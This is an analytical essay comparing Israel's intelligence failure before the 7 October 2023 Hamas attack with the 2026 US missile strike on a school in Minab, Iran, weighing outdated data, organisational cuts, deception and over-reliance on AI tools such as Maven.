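About six hours before the attack, Israeli intelligence learned that dozens of Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards, which would give them better phone connections inside Israel. This was one of five unusual signs that it detected and disregarded that night, according to Israel365 News.

Alerts from Shin Bet and Southern Command reached Halevi's office at around 1:30 a.m., and his staff woke him at 3:30. The officers who discussed the SIM cards knew that Hamas had activated such cards in earlier exercises, concluded that this was probably another one, and left the border forces as they were. Halevi did ask military intelligence to review its information sceptically, without assuming that Hamas wanted to avoid war. Hanauer and Connell call this the first known request of its kind from a senior officer. The offices of Netanyahu and the defence minister received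 word overnight, but the military secretaries did not wake either man.

A sign that appears before both exercises and attacks does little to tell them apart, but the calendar could have helped. Saturdays and the main Jewish holidays make up roughly 62 days a year, or about one day in six. If Hamas would attack only on such a day but held exercises on any day, then SIM card activations just before one of these days should raise the odds of an attack about sixfold. An initial estimate of 2 per cent (odds of 1 to 49) would rise to about 11 per cent (odds of 6 to 49).

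The 2 per cent figure is invented, and Hamas may have preferred certain days for exercises too. Still, a chance of one in nine would have justified waking the border units. Lieutenant Colonel Meir Ohayon, whose battalion was one of the first to respond, said that with an hour's notice he could have closed the roads and put the villages' security squads on alert. But only someone who knew what Jericho Wall said about timing could have made this calculation, and Halevi, by Ynet's account, had never heard of the plan.

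### Which machines bore on warning

"Technology" in accounts of the attack covers several quite different systems, and few of them were AI.

The border barrier was a reinforced concrete wall with movement sensors, cameras and remote-controlled machine guns. It could detect people crossing, but that would have given only a few minutes' notice. In the opening minutes, Hamas drones bombed the generators of communications towers while snipers shot out cameras. Carchidi (2023), in *The October 7 Hamas attack*, distinguishes this from the usual failure of an AI system, in which a model makes mistakes on data unlike its training examples. Hamas cut the sensors' power or destroyed them, rather than causing them to misclassify its fighters.

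Intercepting radio and telephone traffic could have given much earlier warning, but in 2021 intelligence officials cut the staff covering Gaza and stopped collecting at night and at weekends. Unit 8200 also stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios because it thought this "a waste of effort", according to the New York Times. Israeli troops later found such radios on dead attackers. The attack came early on a Saturday, when the unit was not normally collecting from Gaza.

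AI played a larger part in sorting what the unit did collect. A Washington Post investigation of December 2024, summarised in Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'*, described a vast store of data called "the pool" and software that searched it. The software misinterpreted Arabic slang and some keywords. For example, Hamas members often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and The Jerusalem Post reports that an internal audit found the system could not distinguish this use from references to the fruit. Such errors can give analysts too many false alarms or lead them to ignore an important word. But nobody has published an intercept about the October attack that the software missed or mistranslated.

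Ynet's summary also mentions no model that forecast whether Hamas would attack. The systems it describes in most detail are the Gospel, which recommended targets for air strikes, and Lavender, which identified suspected militants and helped to estimate how many civilians a strike might kill. The military had been building its list of targets long before the attack, but the Gospel became prominent afterwards, when the bombing of Gaza used up the existing list. Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* describes wartime uses of facial recognition, audio analysis and Arabic chatbots. AURDIP's *Israel is building a ChatGPT-like tool weaponizing surveillance of Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200 began developing its own Arabic language model before the war and sought help from outside experts after 7 October.

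The failures of these tools in Gaza are therefore poor evidence about why Israel failed to foresee the attack. The tools may have contributed indirectly, by drawing money and talent away from warning. Jones and Pinfold describe a series of reforms after Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon that brought intelligence closer to combat units and used AI to find targets faster. The reforms focused on Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, and its Iranian sponsors. Jones and Pinfold think the reforms helped Israel against Hezbollah in 2024 but had weakened the patient analysis needed to foresee an attack from Gaza.

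### The case against AI

On 10 October, Palazzo and Crowther (2023) argued in *Israel's overreliance on AI was a major cause of its Hamas attack* that Israel collected more data than people could read, so it had to rely on AI analysis that people could only partly supervise. They claimed that Hamas had studied the system since the war of May 2021 and learned to fool it with large amounts of misleading routine information. The mechanism is plausible, but they offered no evidence that Hamas had done this, and there could hardly have been any three days after the attack.

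According to The Washington Post's sources, 60 per cent of Unit 8200's staff worked in engineering and technology by October 2023, twice the share of a decade earlier. They said the unit had cut back on Arabic experts and removed officers who criticised the turn to AI. A former military leader told the newspaper that the unit was "an AI factory". The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, had predicted in a book that within five years AI could replace 80 per cent of intelligence analysts who specialised in foreign languages.

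If the share of engineers and technologists doubled to 60 per cent, the share of other staff fell from 70 to 40 per cent. If the unit stayed the same size, it would have lost about 43 per cent of those other staff. However, the unit may have grown, and the figure does not show how many Arabic analysts covered Gaza, so it is better evidence of a change in priorities than of how much expertise was lost.

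The Post's sources also said that commanders often received reports that did not separate human-source information from AI output. One former senior official doubted that the people writing the reports always knew the difference. McMahon warned of this problem in American analysis, and it would have made any report on Gaza harder to evaluate. It does not explain the response to Sergeant V, whose superiors knew that a person had written her warnings.

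Two former senior officers went further and told the Post that reliance on AI was a key reason for Israel's lack of preparedness. Unit 8200 had long let junior analysts bypass their commanders to raise a warning, and these officers thought the emphasis on technology had eroded that "culture of warning". The events only partly fit this account. Sergeant V did reach a lieutenant colonel and the Gaza Division's intelligence chief, who had the chance to act. But when Unit 8200 briefed the head of military intelligence, Aharon Haliva, for 90 minutes on 3 October, it did not mention its female analysts' warnings about Gaza.

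Most of the Post's sources spoke anonymously, and some may have been on the losing side of the argument over Sariel's reforms. Sariel is also a convenient person to blame because he resigned and accepted responsibility for his part in the failure. But three of the sources said the unit has since stepped up efforts to recruit Arabic-speaking analysts, including some to evaluate its AI systems. If so, its leaders seem to have accepted part of the criticism.

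Others blame the way people used technology. Jacob Rimer, a former senior security official, argues in Ynet's *October 7 failure* that intelligence staff had lost touch with the enemy's language and thinking, partly because they relied increasingly on automatic translation. He also says that alert systems in Unit 8200 were offline before the attack. Rimer consults on AI and cyber security, so he has an interest in clearing the technology of blame, and he gives no sources. He overstates at least one point when he says that Unit 8200 had given up signals intelligence completely. Its staff used it to report on Hamas's drills that summer.

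Carchidi similarly calls the disaster a "human strategic error". He thinks the sensors and cameras worked as designed until Hamas disabled them, but that commanders believed the machines allowed them to keep fewer soldiers on the border. This is still over-reliance, because the army trusted the fence to give enough warning and it could not, however well the sensors worked. The military's inquiry seems to support this reading, since its findings included over-reliance on technological surveillance, according to the Center for Israel Education (2025). There is strong evidence that Israel trusted its border technology too much, but only thin evidence that it put too much trust in an AI system's judgement about Hamas.

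### A belief that survived the evidence

The military's own explanation centres on a mistaken belief about what Hamas wanted. Its summary, quoted in NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), says officers had assumed Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war". They thought Hamas preferred governing Gaza, and that money from Qatar and jobs in Israel gave it something to lose. Israelis call this belief the *conceptzia*, the same name they gave the belief that misled their intelligence service in 1973.

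Some of the evidence for this account predates the attack, so it cannot be a product of hindsight. In a public talk in December 2022, Haliva said he expected the quiet that followed the war of May 2021 to last five years. In September 2023, a review for the Gaza Division reported that six Hamas battalions were training every week. The division's intelligence officer played this down and stressed that Hamas benefited economically from calm.

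The belief also led the military to collect less of the evidence that might have changed it. After Hamas fired thousands of rockets in 2021, the military concentrated on rockets and left only three people in the Gaza Division to study Hamas's ground forces. In 2016 it had downgraded the unit that monitored Arabic social media, and in December 2021 it closed the unit. This left officers with little information on Hamas's fighting ability, which made it easier to dismiss Jericho Wall as a fantasy.

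Many of the people officers ignored were women in junior posts, and several of them blame sexism. Hanauer and Connell give this explanation considerable weight. Jones and Pinfold think sexism may have played a part but warn against overstating it. Officers also dismissed Jericho Wall, which came from Hamas itself, so sexism cannot be the whole explanation. It may still have made officers more likely to dismiss the observers' reports.

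Jones and Pinfold trace the belief to the prime minister's office. They argue that Netanyahu wanted to manage the conflict with the Palestinians without resolving it, and that leaving Hamas in control of Gaza helped keep the Palestinians divided and prevent a Palestinian state. His office also sets the requirements for intelligence. If it asks how to contain Hamas, analysts have little reason to ask whether containment has failed. Troop deployments followed the same priorities. Jones and Pinfold count 32 battalions in the West Bank and two near Gaza, while Hanauer and Connell give 35 and three.

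Netanyahu denies having such a strategy, and much of the evidence for it comes from his political opponents and from reports of private remarks. It is also unclear whether he persuaded the intelligence agencies or they persuaded him. Intelligence assessments had supported the belief since at least May 2021, so he could say he was following professional advice. Shin Bet's director and the head of military intelligence's research division warned him in 2023 that war was becoming more likely, but his defenders say the Shin Bet letter did not mention Gaza. Jones and Pinfold quote Uri Bar-Joseph, the historian of the 1973 failure, as saying that intelligence chiefs feared losing their jobs if they challenged the policy, but Bar-Joseph treats this as unconfirmed.

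The political account therefore explains well why Israel shifted resources away from Gaza, but less well why a lieutenant colonel called a detailed report imaginary. Officers may have absorbed the policy from above or reached the same comfortable conclusion on their own.

### What Hamas staged and what it hid

The military's inquiry also blames strategic deception lasting years, operational deception leading up to the attack and tactical deception on the last night, according to Central Chronicle's *IDF releases findings of October 7 investigation*. DW reports that the investigators used documents found in Gaza and interrogations of senior Hamas militants. Captured documents written before the attack are better evidence than interrogations, because a prisoner may exaggerate or tell interrogators what they want to hear.

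Hamas carried out some of its deception in public. It mostly stayed out of the fighting between Israel and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, in 2022 and 2023. In May 2023, according to the Washington Post, it gave Israel intelligence about that group. Israel365 News reports that Hamas agreed in the same month to attack on 7 October. Hamas also encouraged protests at the fence. These accustomed Israeli soldiers to crowds there and, according to All Israel News, let Hamas probe the defences.

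Hamas kept its real preparations off the channels Israel monitored. Only a few leaders knew the full plan. They gave orders in person or through couriers, avoided computers and mobile phones, and used wired telephone lines. Silence on the monitored channels was therefore misleading, as deception theory predicts. The Shin Bet managers who waited for further intelligence had assumed their service would probably hear of an attack, but Hamas was hiding its plans and Israel was listening less.

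There is much less evidence about what Hamas said on the monitored channels. Jones and Pinfold note that Israel had tried to avoid damaging Gaza's mobile network, which let it keep listening. They write that Hamas "likely" took advantage of this by saying what the eavesdroppers expected to hear. This is a reasonable inference, but no one has published recordings or orders that would confirm it.

The known deceptions were aimed at people. Staying out of a war or handing over useful intelligence could mislead generals and ministers just as well if a clerk recorded it on paper. Keeping orders off the telephone deprives both software and human listeners of information. If Hamas did stage telephone conversations, the unit's software may have stored and sorted them with the rest, helping to pass the deception on. But no public evidence shows that Hamas designed false data to exploit a weakness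 in a particular model, as Palazzo and Crowther suggested.

Hamas also practised assaults in front of Israeli cameras, so often that observers became alarmed. Replying to one report, an officer in Unit 8200 said the service had to separate what Hamas did for "posing" from what was realistic. The footage was accurate and the observers had described it correctly, but officers misjudged what the drills meant.

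The claim that Hamas deceived Israel for many years calls for some caution. It suits the military, since being outwitted by an enemy is less embarrassing than ignoring one's own staff. It also implies that all of Hamas's earlier restraint was part of a plot. According to Israel365 News, the inquiry dated the decision to attack to April 2022. Before then, Hamas's leaders may well have wanted temporary calm while they built up their forces, and Israeli analysts who reported that Hamas wanted calm would have been partly right. The case for deliberate deception is much stronger after that date. But the belief was well established by then, and Israel might have kept it without Hamas's help.

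### What the five questions rule out

Officers in Unit 8200, the Gaza Division, Southern Command and Shin Bet all saw the contrary evidence and set it aside. This answers what is, in this case, the easiest of the five questions for separating the causes of a failure. It also makes automation bias a poor explanation for the central mistake. As far as the public record shows, these officers rejected human warnings in favour of their own opinion, and no machine advised them to.

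Contrary evidence clearly existed, but not all of it entered the systems that could have combined it, and even good software cannot connect reports it does not have. After families of dead and kidnapped observers complained to Netanyahu, he said his son, who had served in combat intelligence, had told him the observers' reports were "pure gold" but were "not going into a database". His account rests on his son's word, and he has an obvious interest in blaming the military's procedures. But the claim fits the other evidence that warnings travelled by email and that the head of Unit 8200 had not seen the unit's own most important find.

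Senior staff, not junior analysts, made the decisions about checking, such as ending weekend coverage of Gaza, closing the social media unit and leaving three people to study thousands of fighters. These organisational choices would have weakened an intelligence service even if it had used no AI.

Israel would probably have missed the warning signs even without its tools, since in 1973 the same kind of belief led it to dismiss the same kind of evidence. Technology may have made the disaster worse, because commanders who did not trust the fence might have kept more soldiers behind it. But they might also have left those soldiers in the West Bank, where they thought the danger was greater, so it is hard to say how much of the thin defence was due to technology.

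Some of the intelligence was false because Hamas feigned moderation, but the most valuable items were genuine. The Israelis believed that Hamas had written the Jericho Wall plan but doubted that Hamas could carry it out.

The answers attribute the failure mostly to the fixed belief and the organisation that protected it, with border technology as a contributing cause, but they do not rule out a role for AI. Investigators would need to know which intercepts the software set aside in the last months, and whether any of them mentioned the attack. Neither the military's published summaries nor the press reports contain this information.

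### Why the devil's advocate did not help

After the 1973 failure, Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's-advocate unit to prevent similar mistakes by challenging accepted assessments. The unit had direct access to top officials, but by 2023 it consisted of one civilian employee of the military and a few reservists.

Its head told Israel's Channel 12 that he had challenged the assumption that Hamas wanted quiet. He said he had argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because it saw deep changes under way in the strategic situation. By his account, he sent written assessments to senior political and military officials on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an intelligence meeting on the 26th and briefed the head of military intelligence on the 27th. He gave this account after the attack and it favours him, but an inquiry could check it against the dated assessments.

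The warning may have been too general to act on. In the published account, he did not name a day or predict a ground invasion, and a "confrontation" could have meant another round of rockets, which Israel had often managed. Other parts of the service had more specific evidence, such as Sergeant V's comparison of the drills with Jericho Wall. Hanauer and Connell point out that the unit's independence freed it from groupthink but cut it off from the analysts who wrote the main assessments.

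People also discount objections from someone whose job is to object, a problem Betts had identified decades earlier. Suppose the unit disputes 40 assessments a year and is right about two of them. A general who ignores every objection will be right 95 per cent of the time and may feel that experience supports him. He can do better only by asking which errors would be disastrous, since a wrong assessment of Gaza would do far more harm than a wrong assessment of a distant country's budget.

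More staff would have let the unit examine more subjects and gather better evidence, but Hanauer and Connell doubt that any amount of money would have persuaded leaders so committed to their belief. They recommend training all analysts to test assumptions and giving dissenters a protected channel to senior officials, though they concede that such a channel would not make the officials more receptive. The unit's head had already reached the most senior leaders in person, so better access would probably not have been enough.

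Their proposal for war games is more promising because it does not depend on winning an argument about what Hamas wanted. Officers could have played the part of Hamas, using Jericho Wall and the forces Hamas was known to have, to see whether a few thousand men could get through a fence guarded by two or three battalions. A devil's advocate with the power to order such a test, or to have Unit 8200 resume listening to Hamas's handheld radios for two weeks, could have produced new evidence without first convincing a general that he was wrong.

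## The school strike in Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a southern city near the Strait of Hormuz. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. The missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a September 2026 Bloomberg News investigation in the Los Angeles Times. The strike killed more children than any other American targeting error this century.

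In 2023, Israel's intelligence services misjudged what an enemy would do. The question at Minab was much simpler. It was what a building was for, and the answer could be found in satellite pictures and on the internet. AI also played a larger part in the work than it had in 2023. US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters running the war, prepared its targets with the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's software for combining intelligence on one map. Within days, critics blamed AI for the deaths.

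The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Donald Trump said in March that Iran had carried out the strike, and the Pentagon has not released its inquiry. Almost everything known about the causes therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### Why the death tolls differ

The American news agency AP reconstructed the day from videos, satellite pictures and interviews. That evening, doctors at the local hospital estimated that they had at least 108 bodies and warned that the true number was probably higher. State media reported about 150 dead the next day and 168 soon afterwards. Outsiders could not check these figures because Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet, families feared punishment for speaking, and months later there was still no public list of names. The blast had also left many remains unrecognisable.

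Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, spent months identifying victims from open sources. It named 157 of the dead, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 26 school staff. It puts the full toll between 157 and 168. Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed parents, teachers and first responders, counted at least 156 dead, 120 of them children, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

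Iranian sources give higher figures. Officials said in March that at least 175 people had died, and CNN cites state media as reporting the deaths of 168 children and 14 teachers, which would make 182. That total appears to be a mistake, because AP reports that state media gave 168 as the whole death toll, and 14 teachers is barely half the number of staff whom Airwars identified by name. Someone may have mistaken the total death toll for the number of children.

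### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) navy. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence was built to separate it from the base, according to a visual investigation by the New York Times (2026). The watchtowers near the building were removed, three public entrances were opened, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Commercial satellite images from 2018 show a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

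The American record did not change, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the military develop targets, sent Centcom a code that still marked the building as a military target. Centcom officers worked out the coordinates from this old data. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report from March by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, gave much the same account, citing two people briefed on the inquiry.

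At least one analyst had noticed the changes by 2019 and logged a note about them, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. A US official told AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school, while officials who spoke to Bloomberg said only that the analyst had recorded modifications to the site. The difference matters because a note identifying a school should have taken the building off the target list, but a note about new walls would have called only for another look.

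The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises earlier reporting on the note, explains why it did not lead to a correction. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors had flagged long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to MIDB. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

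The Decoder also reports, citing the New York Times, that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence had stood for at least two years and the play markings were already there. Newer imagery would have helped, but anyone who compared even the old imagery with the database entry should have had doubts. The entry was even older, as CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets, including the data on the base beside the school, was more than ten years old.

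The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of hospitals, schools, mosques and other protected places, which might have saved the school. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 2024, told AP that the list was well known to be out of date, and that work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office. Bryant has an interest in defending his old programme, but he knew the work first-hand.

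Analysts updated some records before the war, but they began with mobile and higher-threat sites and left fixed ones largely unverified, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), an Anadolu Agency summary of CNN's reporting. That order makes sense for finding targets, since a missile launcher can move in an hour. It is a poor order for protecting civilians, because a building at the same coordinates may now have a different use.

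### March: human error

The first detailed explanation appeared on 11 March, when The New York Times reported that the preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. The newspaper also reported that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. Officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and pointed to a kind of human error common in wartime. The Washington Post (2026), which interviewed more than a dozen people in the United States and Israel, also reported a probable intelligence error.

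The New York Times compared the strike with the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The CIA had used old maps and mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. The attack killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were "spread thin". No modern AI was involved in the Belgrade bombing, so an outdated record and an unchecked assumption are enough to cause such a strike.

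Albergotti (2026) made the fullest case for this explanation in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Former military officials told him that the base would have been a "deliberate target", which staff select in advance from a list built up over decades and open to review by military lawyers. They said AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. By this account, people collected the intelligence on Minab, failed to notice the changes, and would have reviewed the target again in the last day or two before the strike.

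This account is convincing about where the mistake began but weaker on why nobody caught it, because most of Albergotti's evidence concerns how the United States normally picks targets. His sources could not say whether anyone had asked for an automated comparison of old and new pictures. The officials who blamed human error had also admitted that they did not know why nobody had double-checked the data. Human Rights Watch (2026) started from that gap. It said that relying on outdated information would suggest a breakdown in the military's safeguards, and asked Congress to examine what part AI played in determining targets.

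### July: warnings that commanders set aside

On 7 July CNN reported, citing three sources, that the staleness of the data had been noticed. The Pentagon's target-development platform included alerts calling for old intelligence to be rechecked, and senior commanders approved the strikes anyway. A later CNN report by Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, said two of the sources described the commanders as acting for "expediency" while rushing to supply targets for the start of the war.

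Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* describes the warnings as flags on records that were out of date and needed review. Such a flag shows how old an entry is, but not whether anything at the site has changed. No published account says that anyone told a general about the school, although the phrase "ignored warnings" can suggest it.

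An example with invented figures shows why a commander might override flags like these, and why doing so habitually is dangerous. Suppose 400 of the first 1,000 targets carried a flag, and one flagged site in a hundred had become a school or a clinic. A commander who overrode a single flag would have a 99% chance of being right. Overriding all 400 would send missiles at four protected buildings, and the commander could not tell from the screen which four they were.

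CNN's report also makes simple automation bias less likely. If the report is correct, the software gave a sound warning and people rejected it. This isn't quite algorithm aversion either, because none of the sources reports that the commanders disbelieved the alerts. They seem to have accepted that the data was old and decided they could not wait for better data.

### September: the Pentagon's own account

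In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry described its findings to Bloomberg. They blamed the buildup of many small decisions rather than a single catastrophic one, and cited causes that the March reports had not mentioned or had played down.

One factor was haste. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time to settle the target list. Nobody has published the number of reviewers, so the time spent on each target is unknown. If 1,000 targets went through a final review in 48 hours, a single team working without a break would have had just under three minutes for each, while twenty teams sharing the list would have had nearly an hour.

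Another factor was the loss of staff whose job was to protect civilians. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's own team from ten to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine, but the rules did not require them, and Centcom had decided to leave the group out of its planning. The officials were unsure whether a review would have raised doubts about the school. However, the specialists' work included mapping the civilians around a target, and they looked for features like the school's play markings and separate entrances.

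The officials also said that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven. Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take staff hours, but Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. Some personnel expected the software to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this.

Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users' understanding of a tool often differs from the contract.

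Both statements can be true, because Maven may have worked exactly as the contract required while its users trusted it to do something else. That would be over-reliance, because the lack of a warning from a program that was never built to detect stale data is no evidence that the data on Minab was current. Israeli leaders made a similar mistake in 1973 when they took comfort from listening devices that nobody had switched on.

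Palantir's defence is incomplete. After the strike, the company built a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed, according to a person familiar with the matter. Evidently the function was possible and users wanted it. Former senior officers who now work for Palantir were inside Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, so the company was well placed to learn what staff believed about the tool. As in Ding's military cases, the failure may have begun with the software's requirements.

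The July and September accounts do not fit together easily. If the targeting platform displayed alerts about old records, it is odd that staff were relying on Maven to raise them. The alerts may have appeared in the databases while the planners were working in Maven. Or they may have reached senior commanders while more junior staff assumed that anything still on the list had passed a check. Neither explanation has been confirmed in a published account. The difference matters because a better connection between the systems would fix the problem if the planners never saw the alerts, but would have changed nothing if the commanders saw them and went ahead.

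### Whether Maven or Claude chose the school

News reports disagree about whether AI "picked" the school, partly because the word can refer to several steps. A person puts a site on the list of candidate targets, a person or software ranks the candidates for a particular day, and a commander approves the strike.

People took the first of these steps at Minab years before the war. Bloomberg writes that the site, with its uncorrected military label, "was fed into Maven along with other potential targets", so the software did not discover it. Bloomberg adds that the site "ultimately emerged" as a recommended target for the first day, which leaves open whether the recommendation came from Maven's ranking or from planners. Albergotti reports that Maven can suggest targets and help to rank them, so a machine recommendation is plausible. It would not have been surprising, because the IRGC navy was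 a high priority for Centcom anyway.

The Decoder states that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports instead that Claude "does not directly create targets" and works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti describes an even more limited role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents.

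The version reported by The New York Times and Albergotti deserves more weight than The Decoder's, because they had their own sources on this strike while The Decoder was summarising earlier press reports. The figure of 1,000 is also suspiciously close to the number of targets the military hit that day. In retelling, the number of targets that passed through a system that included Claude may have become the number that Claude proposed. No public evidence shows whether Claude processed any document about the school.

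### Whether AI could have caught the mistake

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. An internet search would have found the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. Computer vision can compare two satellite images pixel by pixel and mark new walls or gates. If Albergotti is right, the US military used too little AI at Minab and used it in the wrong place.

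The technical claim is probably right, because fences, entrances and painted playgrounds are large, lasting changes that are far easier to detect than a patterned sheet on a car roof. Palantir's new function has reportedly caught anomalies already, which gives the claim some support. But the person who reported this gave no numbers, and the function's usefulness also depends on how many false alarms it raises.

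The larger difficulty is that the warning signs had already been detected. An analyst had seen the changes seven years earlier, and according to CNN the system had flagged the old records. A model that compared pictures would have given the same commanders one more warning in the same week. To help, the comparison would have had to run automatically on every target, because reviewers would normally have asked for it only after noticing something odd themselves. A positive result would also have had to block the strike until a named person cleared it. These are organisational rules, and Centcom could have applied them to the alerts it already had.

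Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told Albergotti that there would be a risk of over-reliance on machine outputs and of "short-circuiting critical human review". The Decoder cites him as saying, in response to the earlier reporting about the 2019 note, that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field that had withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work. His complaint about the shortage of skilled staff is harder to dismiss as a defence of Maven, because he dates the shortage to his own time in charge.

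### What the inquiries have and have not established

A strike like this normally leads to a battle damage assessment in three stages. Analysts completed the first two within a week, and these indicated that the United States had hit the school. The third, in which the DIA usually reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July, because nobody had ordered it.

A US official told CNN that the separate Pentagon inquiry was meant to replace this stage, because an independent body should investigate agencies that might share the blame. This argument has some merit, since the DIA had supplied the faulty data. But CNN's other sources said both reviews could have gone ahead together. They also said Centcom had locked away interviews that might have helped officers still choosing targets in Iran. One source thought leaders were in "damage control", a year after a DIA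 assessment had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites.

The investigating officer gave Centcom a first version of the report in April. In October, advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to the Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. As of early December, there was still no news of its publication.

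Until the report appears, it is hard to rule out that the sources' interests shaped their accounts. An officer who approved the list benefits if Maven is blamed, and an official who opposed the staff cuts benefits if the cuts are blamed. Agreement between outlets is also weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them may have spoken to the same few people. The outdated record is the best-established cause. Officials described it to at least four news organisations, and commercially available satellite images with known dates show that the building had changed. The claim about over-reliance on Maven comes from one set of officials who spoke to one news organisation.

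Without settling these points, the United Nations' independent fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September that American forces had not taken every practicable step to confirm that their target was a military site, according to the Los Angeles Times. The mission called this worse than negligence and found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another the same day, which killed 22 people in Lamerd, were war crimes. Hindustan Times notes that the 18-page report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The finding would stand whether the failure to check resulted from software, haste or staff cuts.

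### The five questions applied to Minab

The five questions for separating the causes of a failure can be answered more clearly here than for Israel in 2023. The hardest is whether Centcom would have made the same mistake without Maven. The Belgrade bombing suggests that it could have. The base was an obvious target in a war against Iran's navy, and Maven did not create the error, because the wrong label came from a database decades older than Maven. But Maven may have made it possible to act on so many unchecked records at once. If planners had needed hours for each list, they might not have had 1,000 targets ready for the first day, and a shorter list might have left out a building that nobody had checked.

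Contrary evidence existed. The 2019 note was stored in an unconnected system, so neither Maven nor the target developers received it, which suggests an organisational failure. Other evidence was available to anyone who checked current satellite pictures or the open internet.

Commanders set aside a warning about the age of their data, which shows a willingness to risk other people's lives more than an attachment to a theory. There is little sign of a fixed belief like the Israeli *conceptzia*, and no report describes an officer who heard that the building was a school and refused to accept it.

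Senior leaders decided how much checking there would be. The White House set the pace, Hegseth cut the staff, and commanders overrode the alerts. Vetting the intelligence behind a target was optional. It remains unclear whether Centcom did it, although a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. A more sceptical analyst using Maven could have opened a recent picture of the site, but she would have had to pick it from a very long list with no particular reason to suspect it.

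The evidence suggests that over-reliance was probably one of several causes, and that it was an error of omission, in which staff treated the absence of an alarm as a check. The experiments on machine advice mostly tested a different error, in which people follow a machine's wrong answer. Nobody has reported how long anyone looked at the Minab entry, or how often Centcom's staff overruled Maven, so it is impossible to tell from this case how strong the habit of over-reliance was.

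### An outdated record without a deceiver

The data on the school was out of date, but no published report alleges that Iran falsified it. The school operated openly behind brightly painted walls. Iran's government later made heavy use of the deaths in its propaganda, as AP and Amnesty International have described, but that is not evidence that it planned them. The only suggestion of fakery concerns the aftermath. Trump told Fox News in July, without giving evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be "AI generated".

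The Minab strike therefore cannot show how well an opponent can mislead an intelligence service through its machines. Nobody caused the error deliberately, no model misread a picture so far as is known, and a single accident gives no success rate for deliberate attempts. But nobody stopped the wrong entry as it passed through the database, the software and the human reviews, and those checks would have been no more likely to catch an error that an enemy had caused deliberately. The easiest way to exploit them would be to quietly move a headquarters out of a known building, so that the outdated record led to a strike on the old site without any forgery.

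Some proposed fixes would create new ways to deceive analysts. Targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person for review. That could well have saved the children in Minab, but it would also give an opponent a reason to list a fake school at the site of a missile depot. The reviewer would then need evidence harder to fake than a map entry, such as several months of satellite images showing children in the yard on school days and an empty yard at weekends.
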